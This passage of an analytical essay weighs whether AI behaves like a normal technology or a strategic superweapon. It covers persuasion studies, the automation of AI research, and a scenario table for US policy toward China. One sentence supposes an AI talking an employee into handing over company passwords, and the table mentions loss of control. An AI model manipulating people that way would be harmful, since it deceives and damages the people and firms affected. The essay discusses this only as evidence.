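| Adoption and profit | Little, because the advantage comes from the laboratory | Slow spread, with profits coming later | 22% of US firms; 37% report an effect on profits (August 2026) | Poorly while the figures are low |
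| Productivity | Little before the breakthrough, then possibly a jump | Small gains for years | Coding up to 180% higher, releases 30% (September 2026) | Poorly now, well if it jumps |
| State control | Takeover, secrecy and guarded sites | Private companies under ordinary regulation | Anthropic listed on Nasdaq (November 2026) | Moderately, because it shows what officials believe |

Only evidence on research automation and recovery from cyberattacks could quickly settle much of the argument. Outsiders cannot properly check the evidence on research automation, and nobody has published a good data series on recovery from cyberattacks.

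### Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests

Narayanan and Kapoor included several predictions in their 2025 essay so that people could test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They think humans already perform close to the limit of what is possible in many fields, because some events are too random for anyone to predict well. They therefore expect that AI will not forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools. Elections are a good test because they have clear results, though it would take many of them to separate skill from luck.

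Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the idea that human persuaders are near the limit, but it does not quite refute the prediction. People often choose to give to charity, so donating is not clearly against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection in 2025 to a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. AI that could talk an employee into handing over a company's passwords would be stronger evidence against their prediction, and would also matter more to the superweapon argument.

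They also expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, without a single moment at which AI started improving itself. So far this has held up, since METR found that people remained in control of Anthropic's research and mostly used AI as an assistant. But if the figures are right, automation's share of research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is fast for a gradual change. Their prediction would look much worse if the next doubling took two months and people no longer made the important decisions.

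Their last two predictions will take longer to test. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, and more and more jobs to involve supervising AI. The adoption figures are consistent with the first, but they cover all firms, and data from hospitals and power grids would be a better test. The second is a weak test, because companies might hire many supervisors even if AI were about to become decisive.

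### Planning before the evidence settles

Governments will have to make most of their choices before these tests are finished. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman offer a method for making those choices. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The combinations of answers give eight possible worlds.

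| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What Washington should emphasise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls, and talk to Beijing about loss of control |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety, and reassure other countries |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep researching, but put resilience first |
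| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research, manufacturing and wide adoption |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and broad prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad and openly license safe ones |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

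World 1 is the superweapon framing, and Worlds 7 and 8 are close to the general-purpose technology framing. Worlds 3 and 4 are a useful addition because they have superintelligence but no lasting lead. Someone who believed METR's estimate and expected rivals to stay only a few months behind should take these worlds seriously. A Manhattan Project would make little sense in either, because others would soon copy whatever it built.

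Sullivan and Feldman want officials to take the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. Officials should also ask what would limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even if those are less likely. They should prefer policies that work in several worlds or that a later government could reverse. Policies on energy, chips, basic research, talent and risk management work in most of the eight worlds. The intelligence agencies would watch how fast the frontier was moving, how quickly rivals copied it and how much China was investing. The government would keep a plan ready for each world.

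When the two framings give opposite advice, it is especially helpful to consider which choices can be reversed. A government can lift an export control, though Huawei may have taken the customers by then. It cannot take back chips it has sold or model weights that people have downloaded. A government unsure which framing fits might therefore delay publishing the most capable models while spending heavily on adoption and on repairing software, which would be useful in all eight worlds.

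The method has limits. Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities, so two officials could use the same table and choose different base cases. Governments' actions can also change which world they are in. Sullivan and Feldman predict that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so a plan for World 2 might last only a few weeks. And preparing eight plans could become a way to avoid deciding which one to fund.

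Governments could reduce these problems by deciding in advance which measurements would make them change course. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. If outsiders estimated that each extra index point made research more than 15% more productive, and there were signs that rivals were falling further behind, that would be a reason to move towards the plan for World 1. If rivals were keeping pace, the same estimate would point to World 3 or 4, and to spending the money on defence instead.
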